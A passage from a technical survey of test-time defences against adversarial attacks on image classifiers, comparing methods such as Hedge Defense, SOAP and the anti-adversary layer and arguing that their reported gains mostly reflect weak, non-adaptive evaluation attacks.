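| FAB | 66.70 | 78.82 | 82.28 |
| Square | 71.76 | 77.58 | 83.30 |
| RayS | 72.03 | 79.23 | 82.03 |
| AutoAttack | 66.16 | 67.76 | 72.66 |
| Worst case of nine | 66.15 | 66.24 | 68.61 |

The paper's abstract leads with a 6.5-point gain in accuracy under AutoAttack. In the worst case across all the attacks tested, the gain is about 2.5 points. Adding the other attacks to AutoAttack lowered the static model's accuracy by 0.01 points, but lowered accuracy by 4 points with the defence. Plain PGD, normally the weaker attack, reduced the defended model's accuracy more than AutoAttack did.

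The worst-case gains on the other adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models ranged from about 0.9 to 5.4 points. The best CIFAR-100 model rose from 37.26% to 39.78%. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, Wu and colleagues report a rise from 33.18% to 38.54%, but only against PGD.

Attacks that stop just past the boundary are the easiest to undo. Square and RayS can need thousands of queries per image, so they stop at their first success, right after a candidate that the model still classified correctly. FAB and DeepFool are designed to reach the boundary. Against FAB, random noise alone produced 12.1 of the 15.6 points that Hedge Defense gained. Against PGD, which keeps raising the loss after the prediction has changed, noise produced only 0.2 of the 2.3 points.

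An attack's strength against the static model is therefore a poor guide to its strength against the defence. On TRADES, the static model's accuracy was 54.47% under C&W and 55.83% under PGD. With Hedge Defense, accuracy was 69.98% under C&W and 58.99% under PGD. Wu and colleagues accept that attackers could adapt, for example by letting Square keep searching after its first success or by making FAB keep some distance from the boundary.

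Results for an ordinary classifier, trained without adversarial images, show how misleading these near-boundary attacks can be. FAB cut its accuracy to 0.04%. Hedge Defense restored it to 84.29%, but noise alone restored it to 84.37%, so the 20 gradient steps added nothing. The defended model scored 0% both against PGD and in the worst case, and the defence lowered clean accuracy from 94.78% to 91.50%. Hedge Defense needs an adversarially trained model, which is consistent with the paper's argument.

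### The authors' attacks on their own defence

All of these gains were measured against attackers who ignored the nudge. Wu and colleagues argue that a defence should "never interfere with the attacking stage" because including the nudge in the attack can make it much weaker. But if one way of including the nudge fails, a real attacker can try another or leave it out.

They tried two defence-aware attacks. The first followed each attack step with a single defensive step on the same image. Robust accuracy rose above 80%, probably because each defensive step undid part of the attack's progress.

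The second was a form of BPDA. At each attack step, Wu and colleagues ran the full defence on the current image, computed the gradient of the true class's loss at the nudged image, and used it to update the un-nudged image. The exact gradient would also include second derivatives of the summed loss, but they left these out because they found that they were extremely small and took a lot of computation.

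Wu and colleagues tested this attack on RST, a model trained with extra unlabelled images. Under PGD aimed at the static model, RST had 63.17% accuracy alone and 66.38% with Hedge Defense. The defence-aware attack lowered accuracy with the defence to 65.78%, but its images were less effective against RST alone, which kept 67.08% accuracy. They subtracted 63.17 from 65.78, concluded that a gain of 2.61 points remained, and wrote that their defence had survived all the defence-aware attacks they tried.

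Wu and colleagues' own results show that this attack was weak. For the same defended model, worst-case accuracy over the nine attacks that ignored the nudge was 63.10%, almost three points lower than under the attack designed to beat it. One likely reason is that the attack used a single random start at each step, while the defence draws new noise when it makes its final prediction, so an image tuned to one start may fail on another. EOT is designed for this problem, but they tried it only on the random-noise control. They stated that random gradients are not a problem for Hedge Defense, even though the first line of its algorithm adds random noise.

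They also checked for the usual signs of obfuscated gradients and found none. A one-step attack left TRADES with 68.21% accuracy, compared with 58.99% for PGD, and attacks with access to the weights did better than query attacks. Both results are what we would expect from a static model whose gradients are not obfuscated. But PGD and the other white-box attacks in these comparisons followed the static model's gradients, so the results provide little evidence about gradients computed through the nudge.

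Later tests found no consistent gain. Croce and colleagues reduced one defended model's accuracy to 61.0%, compared with 63.0% for its static version. In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, Kulkarni and Weng (2024) measured changes of between −0.40 and +0.10 percentage points on three others.

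## Using agreement between views, models or auxiliary tasks to choose the direction

The anti-adversary layer and Hedge Defense both choose their direction using one model's class probabilities for one image, and the attacker has changed those probabilities. Other defences look for evidence that the attack may have left intact by comparing the model's outputs on two versions of the image, using a task other than classification, or measuring how far the image is from each class. This evidence helps only if the attacker cannot make all of it support the same wrong class.

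### Two views of the same image

A classifier should give a photograph and its mirror image the same label. An attack on the original may work less well on the mirror image, so a large difference between the two outputs suggests an attack. Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021), in *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervised Learning*, turn this into a defence, SOAP, which nudges the image until the outputs match. Writing z for the model's logits and a for a fixed flip and crop, the objective is

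min_r ‖ z(x' + r) − z(a(x' + r)) ‖², with each pixel of r at most ε_d

The formula contains no class label, so the defender can compute it for any image. Shi and colleagues also tried two other auxiliary tasks, predicting the image's rotation and reconstructing the image from the network's internal features. They trained the network on classification and the auxiliary task together, without adversarial training. They added random noise to the training images so that the network would tolerate any perturbation that remains after the nudge.

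SOAP nudges the image in five signed steps of 4/255. Because the defender doesn't know the attack budget, SOAP repeats the procedure for a range of defence budgets and keeps the smallest one that gives the lowest loss. Croce and colleagues counted eleven budgets, each with five steps and two views, for a total of 110 forward and backward passes before the final prediction. They measured an inference time 518 times that of the static model.

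Shi and colleagues report these accuracies for a small CIFAR-10 network, with PGD aimed at the classifier without the nudge.

| | Clean (%) | PGD, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no nudge | 90.54 | 0.00 |
| SOAP training, no nudge | 86.36 | 0.15 |
| SOAP, budget with the lowest loss | 84.07 | 51.42 |
| SOAP, best budget for the true label | 94.06 | 62.29 |

The last row isn't a usable defence, because it uses the correct label to choose each image's budget, but it does show how well the loss identifies the right class. For about 10% of clean images, some budget led to the correct class, but a different budget had the lowest loss.

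A linear model with two classes shows why the loss is an unreliable guide. Let m₁ be the true class's margin on the image and m₂ its margin on the mirror image, leaving out the crop. The gradient of (m₁ − m₂)² has opposite signs at each pixel and its mirror-image pixel, so any nudge along it changes the two margins by equal and opposite amounts. Minimising the loss therefore moves both margins to their average. If the attack leaves m₁ at −1 and m₂ at 2, both end at 0.5 and the prediction is correct. If it leaves m₁ at −3, with m₂ still at 2, both end at −0.5 and the prediction is wrong. Averaging the two margins without a nudge would give the same predictions.

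An attacker can also choose a perturbation that is its own mirror image. This lowers both margins by the same amount, so the difference between them, which is all SOAP measures, does not change. In a deep network, the slopes change as the image moves, so the result can differ from a plain average. However, the loss is still zero whenever the two views agree, whichever class they agree on.

Shi and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the auxiliary task and maximises the classification loss minus β times the auxiliary loss, looking for a misclassified image on which the views already agree. Accuracy rose as β increased. They concluded that knowing about the defence gives the attacker no advantage, but noted that the extra term obfuscated the gradient of the classification loss. Croce and colleagues later cut the same model's accuracy to 3.7% by attacking through the nudge.

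### Restoring a contrastive objective

SOAP needs a specially trained network. The reverse attack, from Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, works with an existing one. They keep the classifier's weights fixed and train a small two-layer network on top of its last features, using clean images only. This network produces a feature vector h for each cropped or recoloured copy of an image. Copies of the same image should have similar vectors, and copies of different images should not. The loss that measures this is

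L_s(x) = −E_{i,j} [ y_ij · log( exp(cos(h_i, h_j)/τ) / Σ_k exp(cos(h_i, h_k)/τ) ) ]

Here cos is the cosine similarity between two vectors, y_ij is 1 when copies i and j both come from x and 0 otherwise, and τ is a constant, which Mao and colleagues set to 0.2. Suppose a copy has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to each of four copies of other images. The loss for that pair is 0.07. If an attack changes the similarities to 0.5 and 0.3, the loss rises to 0.90. Mao and colleagues found that attacks on the classifier raised this loss even though the attacker wasn't trying to raise it.

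The defence starts from random noise and takes 40 gradient steps to lower L_s. After each step, it projects the image back to within ε_d of x', where ε_d is twice the attack budget. Croce and colleagues point out that the released code takes the copies of other images from the same batch, so the prediction for one image can depend on the other images in its batch.

On the CIFAR-10 model with the highest reported accuracy, the defence raised accuracy from 60.22% to 67.79% under AutoAttack, but only from 60.90% to 63.83% under C&W. On the AWP model, accuracy under one variant of PGD rose from 63.64% to 63.69%. As with Hedge Defense, the size of the gain depends mostly on which attack the evaluator runs against the static model. Even when the nudge restored the correct class, it brought the image's features only about 10% closer to those of the clean image.

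Mao and colleagues offer a supporting theorem that predicting with the correct self-supervised label raises an upper bound on accuracy if the label carries information about the class that the attacked image doesn't. But a higher upper bound need not mean higher accuracy. And since the defence computes the nudge r from x', random noise and unrelated images, x' + r cannot contain more information about the true class than x' did. At best, the nudge makes that information easier for the classifier to use.

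Mao and colleagues also consider an attacker who knows the defence and maximises L(f(x'), y) − λL_s(x'). They accept that with a large λ, the attacked image already has a low contrastive loss, which leaves the defence nothing to reverse. But they argue that the attack on the classifier is then weaker, because the attacker has used part of the budget to lower the contrastive loss. When they raised λ from 0 to 10, the defence's advantage shrank while accuracy rose. They call this a "lose-lose situation for the attacker" and ran their remaining experiments with λ at 0, so the attacks in those experiments ignore the defence.

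The trade-off is real, but this attacker is solving a harder problem than necessary. The attack only needs the image to be misclassified after the nudge, whatever its contrastive loss was before. When Croce and colleagues attacked the whole defence, it was slightly less robust than the static model.

### A discriminator trained to recognise attacks

AID-purifier, which Hwang and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses a more direct signal. They train a discriminator g, an auxiliary network that reads the classifier's intermediate activations and estimates the probability that the input is adversarial. The defence then lowers that estimate, usually over ten steps:

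min_r g(x' + r), with each pixel of r at most ε_d

The nudged image's activations must therefore resemble those of clean images. The objective does not specify which class of clean image, so an image that the classifier mistakes for an ordinary dog is as good a solution as the original cat. The optimisation may also lower g by fooling the discriminator, as an attacker would, without undoing the attack.

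According to Croce and colleagues, most of the reported gains on adversarially trained models were only one or two points. The exception was SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, where clean accuracy rose by 22 points and robust accuracy by 27. But the static SVHN model was unusually weak. Its robust accuracy was 10.5% in their test, and they could get more than 40% with standard adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, their attack made the full defence less robust than the static model.

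### Trying every class and keeping the nearest

A defender who doesn't know the true class can try them all. Blau, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *Classifier Robustness Enhancement Via Test-Time Transformation*, turn the image into each class in turn and predict whichever class took the least change. They published a revised version as *Class-Conditioned Transformation for Enhanced Robust Image Classification* (2025). For each class i, the defence looks for a change r_i that minimises

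L(f(x' + r_i), i) + (γ/2) ‖r_i‖²

and outputs the class with the smallest ‖r_i‖, the straight-line distance between the original and changed images. The first term makes the classifier see class i, and the second keeps the change small. There is no defence budget. The method relies on a property of adversarially trained networks, whose gradients tend to draw recognisable features of the target class. On an attacked cat, the reasoning goes, a move to "cat" should need only slight changes, while a move to "dog" should need visible dog features.

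In a linear model with two classes, the predicted class always needs the smaller change, so the label stays the same. In a deep network, confidence can rise faster on one side of a boundary than on the other, so a different class may need the smaller change and replace the predicted label.

In a simplified example, images lie along a line, with the model's boundary between "cat" and "dog" at 0. The model is confident of "cat" at −4 and below, and of "dog" at 10 and above. A clean cat is at −4, a clean dog is at 10, and the attacker can move either by 5. The static model misclassifies the cat if the attacker moves it to 1. The distance rule puts the boundary at 3, halfway between the confident regions, so the attacker can't push either image across it. This is a real gain in robustness, not a case of obfuscated gradients. However, the rule would misclassify a clean dog at 2, which the static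 model gets right. Clean accuracy fell in most of the published tests, for example from 91.09% to 88.18% on the strongest CIFAR-10 model.

On that model, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 65.88% to 72.02% at 8/255. On ImageNet, the gains at 4/255 were between 8 and 17 points. In these main tests, Blau and colleagues attacked only the classifier, because they considered attacking the whole method computationally impossible. An attack that stops soon after crossing 0 leaves the image between 0 and 3, where the distance rule relabels it, so we can't tell from these results how many images an attacker could move past 3. The gains were much smaller on attack images computed on an ensemble of other models. On one ImageNet model, accuracy rose from 79.70% to 80.60% under one such attack and from 73.10% to 74.30% under another, while clean accuracy fell from 89.40% to 87.80%.

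Trying every class made inference take 126 to 240 times as long as with the static model on CIFAR-10, and more than 1,000 times as long on CIFAR-100. A faster version tries only the k classes that the classifier ranks highest, but it cannot recover the true class if an attacker pushes it out of the top k. Blau and colleagues designed an attack to exploit this weakness by pushing the true class further down the ranking, rather than only out of first place.

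### Agreement between several models

None of these defences consults a second classifier. A defender could run M models on the incoming image, take the class c that most of them predict, and nudge the image toward it:

min_r Σ_m L(f_m(x' + r), c), with each pixel of r at most ε_d

If the models vote again after the nudge toward their chosen class c, the defence is the anti-adversary layer applied to an ensemble. When the nudge doesn't change the vote, true robust accuracy is the same as the ensemble's without the nudge. If a single model makes the final prediction, the nudge can correct that model, but at best it makes the model output c, which the defender could have output directly. Any robustness therefore comes from the vote and depends on how often an attacker can make a wrong class win.

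If an attack fools each of three models with probability 0.3 and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only if at least two models are wrong, which has probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216. Voting therefore reduces the error rate from 30% to about 22%. Even with full independence, the benefit is smaller at error rates closer to those of real adversarially trained models. For example, if each model is wrong 45% of the time, the majority is wrong 42.5% of the time.

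An attacker has no reason to keep the models' errors independent. Suppose models A, B and C each favour "cat" over "dog" by a margin of 2 on a clean image of a cat. Raising pixel 1 by one level adds 0.1 to all three margins. Raising pixel 2 by one level adds 0.2 to A's margin only, and pixels 3 and 4 have the same effect on B and C. The attacker can raise or lower each pixel by up to 8 levels.

| Image | Margin, A | Margin, B | Margin, C | Majority |
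|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Cat |
| Attack on A alone (pixels 1 and 2 lowered) | −0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Cat |
| Attack on all three (all pixels lowered) | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | Dog |

After the attack on A alone, a full nudge of 8 levels toward "cat" restores A's margin to 2.0. After the joint attack, the models agree on "dog", and a nudge of the same size toward "dog" lowers all three margins to −2.8.

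In this example, the attacker didn't need to change any pixel more to fool all three models than to fool one. A per-pixel limit applies to each pixel separately, so models that rely on different pixels are no harder to fool together than one at a time. The defender does better when a change that fools one model makes another more accurate, but even then the attacker only needs to fool a majority. If B used pixel 2 with the opposite sign instead of relying on pixel 3, no perturbation could fool both A and B, but the attacker could still fool A and C.

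The same limit applies to views and auxiliary tasks. If every view or model gives the same wrong class to some image within the attack budget of a test image, any defence that follows unanimous agreement will misclassify that image, however it computes the nudge. The defence's robust accuracy is therefore at most the share of test images for which no such image exists. That share is at least as high as the robust accuracy of the best single model, so using agreement could improve on that model, but the possible gain depends on how much the models' errors overlap.

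In practice, the images that fool different models or views overlap a good deal. Attacks that Mądry and colleagues transferred from an independently trained copy of their network lowered accuracy more than half as much as a direct attack did, even though they weren't designed to fool both networks. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested attacks that were designed to fool several views or detectors at once. One target was feature squeezing, which compares a classifier's outputs on the original image, a version with fewer colour levels and a smoothed version, and flags the image if they differ too much. Its designers had reported 99.74% detection accuracy against attackers unaware of it. The new attack produced images that the classifier labelled the same way with and without squeezing, and the detector failed to catch them. The paper also tested a combination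 of three detectors that different groups had designed independently. Evading all three took hardly more distortion than evading the strongest one.

### Averaging shifted views

If the robustness comes from the vote, a defender can drop the nudge and combine the views directly. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling* (2021) averaged predictions over transformed copies of an image and found that this improved robustness only when training had used the same transformations. Smoothing images at test time reduced robustness when the model had not been trained on smoothed images. *Simple Post-Training Robustness Using Test Time Augmentations and Random Forest* (2021) replaced the average with a second classifier trained on the logits of many randomly altered copies.

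Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, average inside the network. They shift the image by every whole number of pixels up to d in each direction, which gives N = (2d + 1)² views, and compute a map of features φ for each. They then shift the maps back into line and average them:

φ̂(x') = (1/N) Σ_i A_i φ(g_i x')

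Here g_i is a shift and A_i realigns the features. Let v_i be the attack's effect on the realigned features of view i. If these effects are uncorrelated, their average over N views is typically 1/√N the size of a single effect. With d = 3 there are 49 views, so the attack's effect would shrink to a seventh.

That calculation assumes the effects are uncorrelated. If each pair has correlation ρ, the ratio becomes √(1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ). With 49 views and a correlation of 0.5, the effect shrinks only to 71% of its original size. An attacker who computes the perturbation on the unshifted image may well produce weakly correlated effects, but one who knows about the shifts can look for a perturbation that pushes every view the same way.

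Lao and colleagues tested both kinds of attacker on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. In the last column, the attacker can access every view and its gradients.

| Attack | Static model (%) | Shifted views (%) | Shifted views, informed attacker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.02 | 84.93 | 84.93 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 48.22 | 56.08 | 53.58 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 46.37 | 55.17 | 52.39 |
| C&W | 47.38 | 55.53 | 52.73 |
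| Ensemble of attacks | 45.90 | 53.68 | 50.95 |
| AutoAttack | 44.11 | 49.78 | Not reported |

The informed attacker removed about a third of the gain, leaving five to six points. This is better evidence than the main experiments for the other defences in this section provide, because averaging involves no optimisation at test time and the attacker can compute gradients through every view. The true gain is probably smaller, since AutoAttack was the strongest attack on the static model and Lao and colleagues give no figure for an informed version of it. Increasing PGD from 20 to 100 steps also lowered the defended model's accuracy by another 1.2 points, so the attack may not have converged.

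## Setting the step size, the number of steps and the budget

The step size α, the number of steps K and the defence budget ε_d determine how far a defence moves the image in its chosen direction. Published defences set these values very differently, and some of the tests used to choose them relied on attacks too weak to show which settings were better.

### What each setting controls

Because these defences use only the gradient's sign, each iteration moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient by α, however small the gradient is. Over K iterations, a pixel can move by at most K·α in total, and projection, if used, also caps that total at ε_d.

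Large steps give coarse control. When the anti-adversary layer takes two steps of 0.15, a pixel moves by 0.30 if its gradient keeps the same sign and returns to its starting value if the sign changes. Other outcomes are possible only if a gradient is exactly zero.

With projection, the later steps may change the image very little. In Hedge Defense, a pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the edge of its allowed range in at most four steps, even if it starts at the opposite edge, and projection holds it there for the rest of the 20 steps. The extra steps matter mainly for pixels whose gradient changes sign.

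Each step also adds to inference time. Croce and colleagues found that inference took 8 times as long as with the static model for the two-step anti-adversary layer, and 46 times as long for Hedge Defense with 20 steps. They also warn that gradients computed through many iterations can vanish or explode, and that BPDA can be weaker against long procedures. Raising K can therefore raise measured robust accuracy just by making the attack harder to run.

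### How far the published settings reach

The table gives the main published settings in pixel levels out of 255. The attacker's budget in most of these tests was 8 levels.

| Defence | α | K | K·α | ε_d | Furthest a pixel can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary layer, default | 38.25 | 2 | 76.5 | None | 76.5 |
| Anti-adversary layer, ordinary models | 2.55 | 2 | 5.1 | None | 5.1 |
| Hedge Defense | 4 | 20 | 80 | 8 | 8 |

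The first and last rows have almost the same K·α, but projection keeps Hedge Defense within the attacker's limit. The anti-adversary layer's default exceeds that limit nearly tenfold. Alfarra and colleagues used a much smaller step of 0.01 for models trained without adversarial images. Wu and colleagues copied their step size and number of steps from the PGD attack.

A nudge doesn't have to be invisible, as Xing and colleagues point out for their CLIP defence, but they still limit theirs to 4/255 to stay consistent with earlier attacks. A stronger reason to keep the budget small is that a nudge can move an image into a wrong class. The TRADES model in Wu and colleagues' tests classified 84.92% of clean images correctly, and attacks with a budget of 8/255 cut this to 53.06%. So for about 32% of test images, the model classifies the clean image correctly but there is a wrong class within 8/255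 of it, which a nudge with the same budget can also reach.

### Why larger steps seemed to help the anti-adversary layer

Alfarra and colleagues tested seven step sizes, from 8/255 to 0.3, on the adversarially trained AWP model, with the number of steps K fixed at 2. At every step size, the layer raised accuracy under both Square Attack and AutoAttack by at least 10 points and had almost no effect on clean accuracy. They then fixed the step size α at 0.15 and raised K from 1 to 3, and to 5 in an appendix. More steps gave larger gains, which they took as confirmation that solving the layer's optimisation problem better makes the model more robust.

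They also ran the layer with a single step. The table compares the single-step layer's robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with the two-step default's.

| Model | Static (%) | One step of 10/255 (%) | One step of 0.15 (%) | Two steps of 0.15 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Pre | 55.31 | 58.77 | 72.63 | 76.01 |
| MART | 56.75 | 64.51 | 67.42 | 76.76 |
| HYDRA | 57.64 | 68.98 | 73.59 | 76.39 |
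| AWP | 60.53 | 68.57 | 74.47 | 79.21 |

If the nudge never changes the predicted class, the increase from left to right shows only how many more adversarial images the attack failed to find at each setting.

A larger step hides more of them because it saturates the scores the attack relies on. In the earlier two-class linear example, the static model's loss is 0.37 higher on the halfway image than on the clean one. One step of 10/255 shrinks this difference to 0.01, one step of 0.15 shrinks it to about 0.0000002, and two steps remove it.

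With one step of 10/255, all four CIFAR-10 models kept exactly their static clean accuracy, yet their measured robust accuracy rose by 3.5 to 11.3 points. With one step of 0.15, they lost between 0.05 and 0.21 points of clean accuracy, so the larger step was changing some labels. This fits Croce and colleagues' observation that the layer's rare label changes disappear when the step is smaller, although one of the two CIFAR-100 models still lost 0.08 points at 10/255. If a designer shrinks the step until no labels change, the defence makes the same decisions as the static model but takes more computation.

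Larger steps did not help against every attack. When the single step grew from 10/255 to 0.15 (about 38/255), MART's accuracy under Square Attack fell from 75.47% to 70.00%, and HYDRA's fell slightly. MART also lost the most clean accuracy. The likely cause is overshooting. The larger step can carry some images past the region where the model is confident, which gives Square Attack's random search more errors to find. Adding a second step fully restored MART's clean accuracy.

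### Larger budgets for Hedge Defense

Wu and colleagues varied the settings of Hedge Defense on the TRADES model, using C&W images computed without the nudge. The defence converged within a few steps, as expected from the short distance to the edge of the budget. They then held the attack budget at 8/255 and varied the defence budget, ε_d. Robust accuracy clearly improved at defence budgets from 4/255 to 32/255, and the exact value made little difference.

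They also counted how many wrong predictions the nudge corrected and how many correct ones it made wrong. With ε_d fixed at 8/255, they raised the attack budget toward 8/255. The number of corrected predictions kept growing, while the number made wrong hardly changed. They concluded that "Hedge Defense performs better when attacks get stronger".

A simpler explanation is that a stronger attack leaves more errors to correct. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026), which tests defences for robot-control models, accounts for this by reporting the fraction of the attack's damage that a defence recovers. By that measure, Hedge Defense recovered 51% of the accuracy that TRADES lost to C&W, but only 11% of what it lost to PGD. The budget tests in the main paper therefore used an attack that the defence undoes unusually well, although an appendix repeats them with PGD. Many C&W images probably lie so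 close to the boundary that 4 levels are enough to move them back across it, which would explain why larger budgets added little.

The true-to-false count is still useful because, if it depends mainly on ε_d, a defender can use clean images alone to estimate how much harm a given budget does. The benefit depends on the attack, so estimating it takes much more work.

### One image, three budgets

Suppose an attacker with a budget of 8 levels has altered a photograph of a cat. The logits depend only on how far the pixels move along one fixed pattern that raises some pixels and lowers the rest. Each level of forward movement adds 0.3 to the cat logit, 0.1 to the dog logit and 0.5 to the fox logit. The logits for seven other classes stay at −3.

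The attacker moved the clean image 8 levels backward, so the defender receives an image with logits of 2 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and −2 for "fox". Hedge Defense moves the image forward, which raises all three logits, because raising those of the two likely classes increases its objective by more than raising the fox logit reduces it. The random start averages out over thousands of pixels and can be ignored.

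| Defence budget (levels) | Cat logit | Dog logit | Fox logit | Cat minus dog | Cat minus fox | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 | Dog |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 3.2 | Dog |
| 8 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 | Cat |
| 32 | 11.6 | 6.2 | 14.0 | 5.4 | −2.4 | Fox |

A budget of 4 levels removes most of the dog's lead, but the prediction is still wrong. A budget of 8 returns the image exactly to the clean original. The cat region runs from 5 to 20 levels, so a budget of 32 takes the image through it and 12 levels into the fox region.

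The defence also has to handle the clean image, which starts 8 levels further forward and reaches the fox region after 12 levels. The defence classifies both images correctly only if its budget is between 5 and 12 levels.

### Why a budget tuned on non-adaptive attacks misleads

An attacker who knows about the budget of 8 can defeat it, even though it looks like a good choice in this example. This attacker moves the clean image 8 levels forward instead of backward. The logits become 6.8 for "cat", 4.6 for "dog" and 6.0 for "fox", so the static model still classifies the image correctly. The nudge then adds another 8 levels, which gives 9.2 for "cat" and 10.0 for "fox", so the defended model misclassifies it.

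No other budget would work either. The attacker can submit an image anywhere from 0 to 16 levels along the pattern, and the nudge would have to move every such image to between 5 and 20 levels. The budget would have to be above 5 to move an image at 0 far enough, and below 4 to keep an image at 16 from going too far.

With a small change to the example, the defence could make the image more robust. If the received image had a fox logit of −3, the fox region would begin at 25 levels, and any budget between 5 and 9 would make the image robust. Any budget between 5 and 25 would pass a test that attacks only the static model. This test measures how far one attack's images must move to return to the correct class, but does not detect images that the nudge itself would push into a wrong class.

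Real measurements show the same reversal. When Croce and colleagues attacked Hedge Defense only with images computed on the static model, the defence scored 65.9%, an apparent gain of almost 3 points. When they also attacked through the nudge, the gain became the 2-point loss described earlier. Anyone tuning the defence on the first figure would have kept a setting that weakened the model.

Some defences set the strength separately for each image, as SOAP does when it searches over budgets. *FPT-Noise* (2025), a defence for CLIP, multiplies its noise by a factor

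k = exp(τ − τ_init), limited to between 1 and 6

where τ measures how much the image's features shift under an initial perturbation and τ_init is a baseline. The factor reaches its maximum when τ is about 1.8 above the baseline. Because the defence computes τ from the received image, an attacker can try to control it, and with it the strength of the response.

*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) computes a signal from each image and uses a fitted straight line to convert it into a correction strength. The calibration points came from ten-step PGD attacks with budgets of 1, 4, 8 and 16/255. Further tests used 100-step PGD, C&W, AutoAttack and budgets up to 32/255, but every attack targeted CLIP without the defence, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. So the tests don't include an attacker who searches for misclassified images whose signal produces the wrong correction strength, such as one that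 is too weak.

An adaptive attack needs good settings to test a defence properly. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* includes two adaptive attacks, one of them BPDA, but takes their settings from earlier papers to keep the comparison fair. Identical settings can still favour one defence over another, because one defence's accuracy may keep falling for many more attack steps than the other's.

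### Tuning with the adaptive attack inside the loop

The designer should choose the setting that does best against attacks tuned to that setting. Write s for a choice of α, K and ε_d, D_s for the defended model, and A_s(x) for the image that attack A produces against D_s. The quantity to maximise over s is

(1/N) Σ_i min_A 1[ D_s(A_s(x_i)) = y_i ]

The term in brackets is 1 if the defended model classifies the attacked image correctly and 0 if not. The minimum gives the worst case over the attacks. In practice, the procedure could run as follows.

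1. Divide the labelled images into a tuning set and a test set, and leave the test set alone until the end.
2. Calibrate the attack on the static model by raising its step size and number of steps until accuracy stops falling.
3. List the candidate settings, including a budget of zero. For a defence with a random start, K should be at least 2ε_d/α, so that a pixel can cross its whole range. With α at a quarter of ε_d, that means eight steps.
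4. Run each candidate on clean images and on images that fool the static model, and count the label changes in both directions. Drop any candidate that loses too much clean accuracy. If no labels change at all, treat any gain as a failure of the attack.
5. Attack each remaining candidate separately. Use images transferred from the static model, attacks that see only labels, and gradient attacks through the nudge. Recalibrate the gradient attack for every candidate, and average over several runs if the defence is random.
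6. Keep the candidate with the highest accuracy in the worst case over all the attacks. Give the zero budget the same set of attacks, and drop the nudge if the zero budget wins.
7. Attack the winner again with about ten times as many steps. If its accuracy falls noticeably, strengthen the attack and return to line 5 for all the candidates. Otherwise, evaluate the winner once on the test set.

The calibration in line 2 can greatly change the results. *Median Temporal Ensembling* found that a published attack on robot-control models used a step size one fifth of that at which the attack stopped improving. Raising only the step size cut the models' success rate from 18.5% to 2.5% on one task and from 70.0% to 47.5% on another. A defence tuned against the original attack would have faced a much easier problem.

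In line 5, the transferred images should include those that raised the loss without fooling the static model. Croce and colleagues point out that AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, so a transfer test may consist largely of clean images. An image that has moved close to the boundary without crossing it is a better test, because the nudge may push it across.

Testing the chosen setting on a separate set of images removes the bias that comes from picking the highest score. On 1,000 images, a robust accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the best-scoring of ten equally good settings will probably look a little better than it is, even when all ten are tested on the same images.

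The procedure takes a lot of compute, mainly because each attack step has to run the whole nudge. When Croce and colleagues attacked Hedge Defense, they used five target classes, 50 steps for each and four random runs per step, or 1,000 gradient estimates per image. With the full 20-step nudge, this would have taken 21,000 forward passes per image. They instead attacked a five-step version, which needs 6,000, and then tested the resulting images on the 20-step defence. The shortcut suits Hedge Defense because many pixels reach the edge of the budget within four steps. For a defence that moves more slowly, a shortened version could produce a quite different image, so the designer should compare the two before relying on it.

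## Attacking without going through the nudge: transferred images and label-only queries

Running the whole nudge at every attack step is slow, and an attacker can often avoid it. If attackers have the static model's weights, they can attack that model and submit the resulting image to the defended model. If they can only send images to the defended model, they can search using the labels it returns. Neither attack uses the defended model's gradients or confidence scores, which the anti-adversary layer distorts.

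### The gains against score-based attacks

The layer does best against attackers who rely on scores. Alfarra and colleagues put it in front of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, with the smaller step size of 0.01, and attacked 1,000 test images using up to 10,000 queries each. They used two attacks, NES and Bandits. NES estimates the gradient by comparing the scores of many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Bandits also reuses information from its earlier estimates. For comparison, they tested a defence that adds a little random noise to each incoming image.

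| Attack | Static model (%) | Random noise (%) | Anti-adversary layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7 | 92.9 | 93.7 |
| Bandits | 17.2 | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| NES | 4.8 | 25.5 | 72.7 |

On ImageNet, the layer raised accuracy under NES from 21.0% to 66.0%. Adversarially trained models also improved; the AWP model, for example, rose from 80.1% to 86.9% under NES.

The layer clearly hinders these attacks, probably through the loss saturation described earlier. When Alfarra and colleagues raised the Bandits limit from 5,000 to 10,000 queries, accuracy with the layer didn't fall (it went from 85.5% to 86.4%). The attack had stalled, so the result is weak evidence of how many adversarial images exist.

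### What the SimBA theorem leaves open

Alfarra and colleagues' theorem on SimBA, the attack that tries one random direction at a time, seems to explain these gains. In the theorem, the query bound grows by the factor G(c) when the layer cancels part of each attack step. If SimBA's step is half the largest size the theorem allows, the bound grows by a factor of 1.7 when the layer cancels half of each step, and by a factor of 7.7 when it cancels nine tenths.

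This result requires the layer to step along the direction SimBA has just picked, which in the theorem is a single pixel value. The real layer has no access to the attacker's choice and moves all the pixels at once. The proof in the appendix also assumes, though the main text omits this, that if a step one way raises the loss, a step the other way lowers it. This fails near a peak or a valley of the loss.

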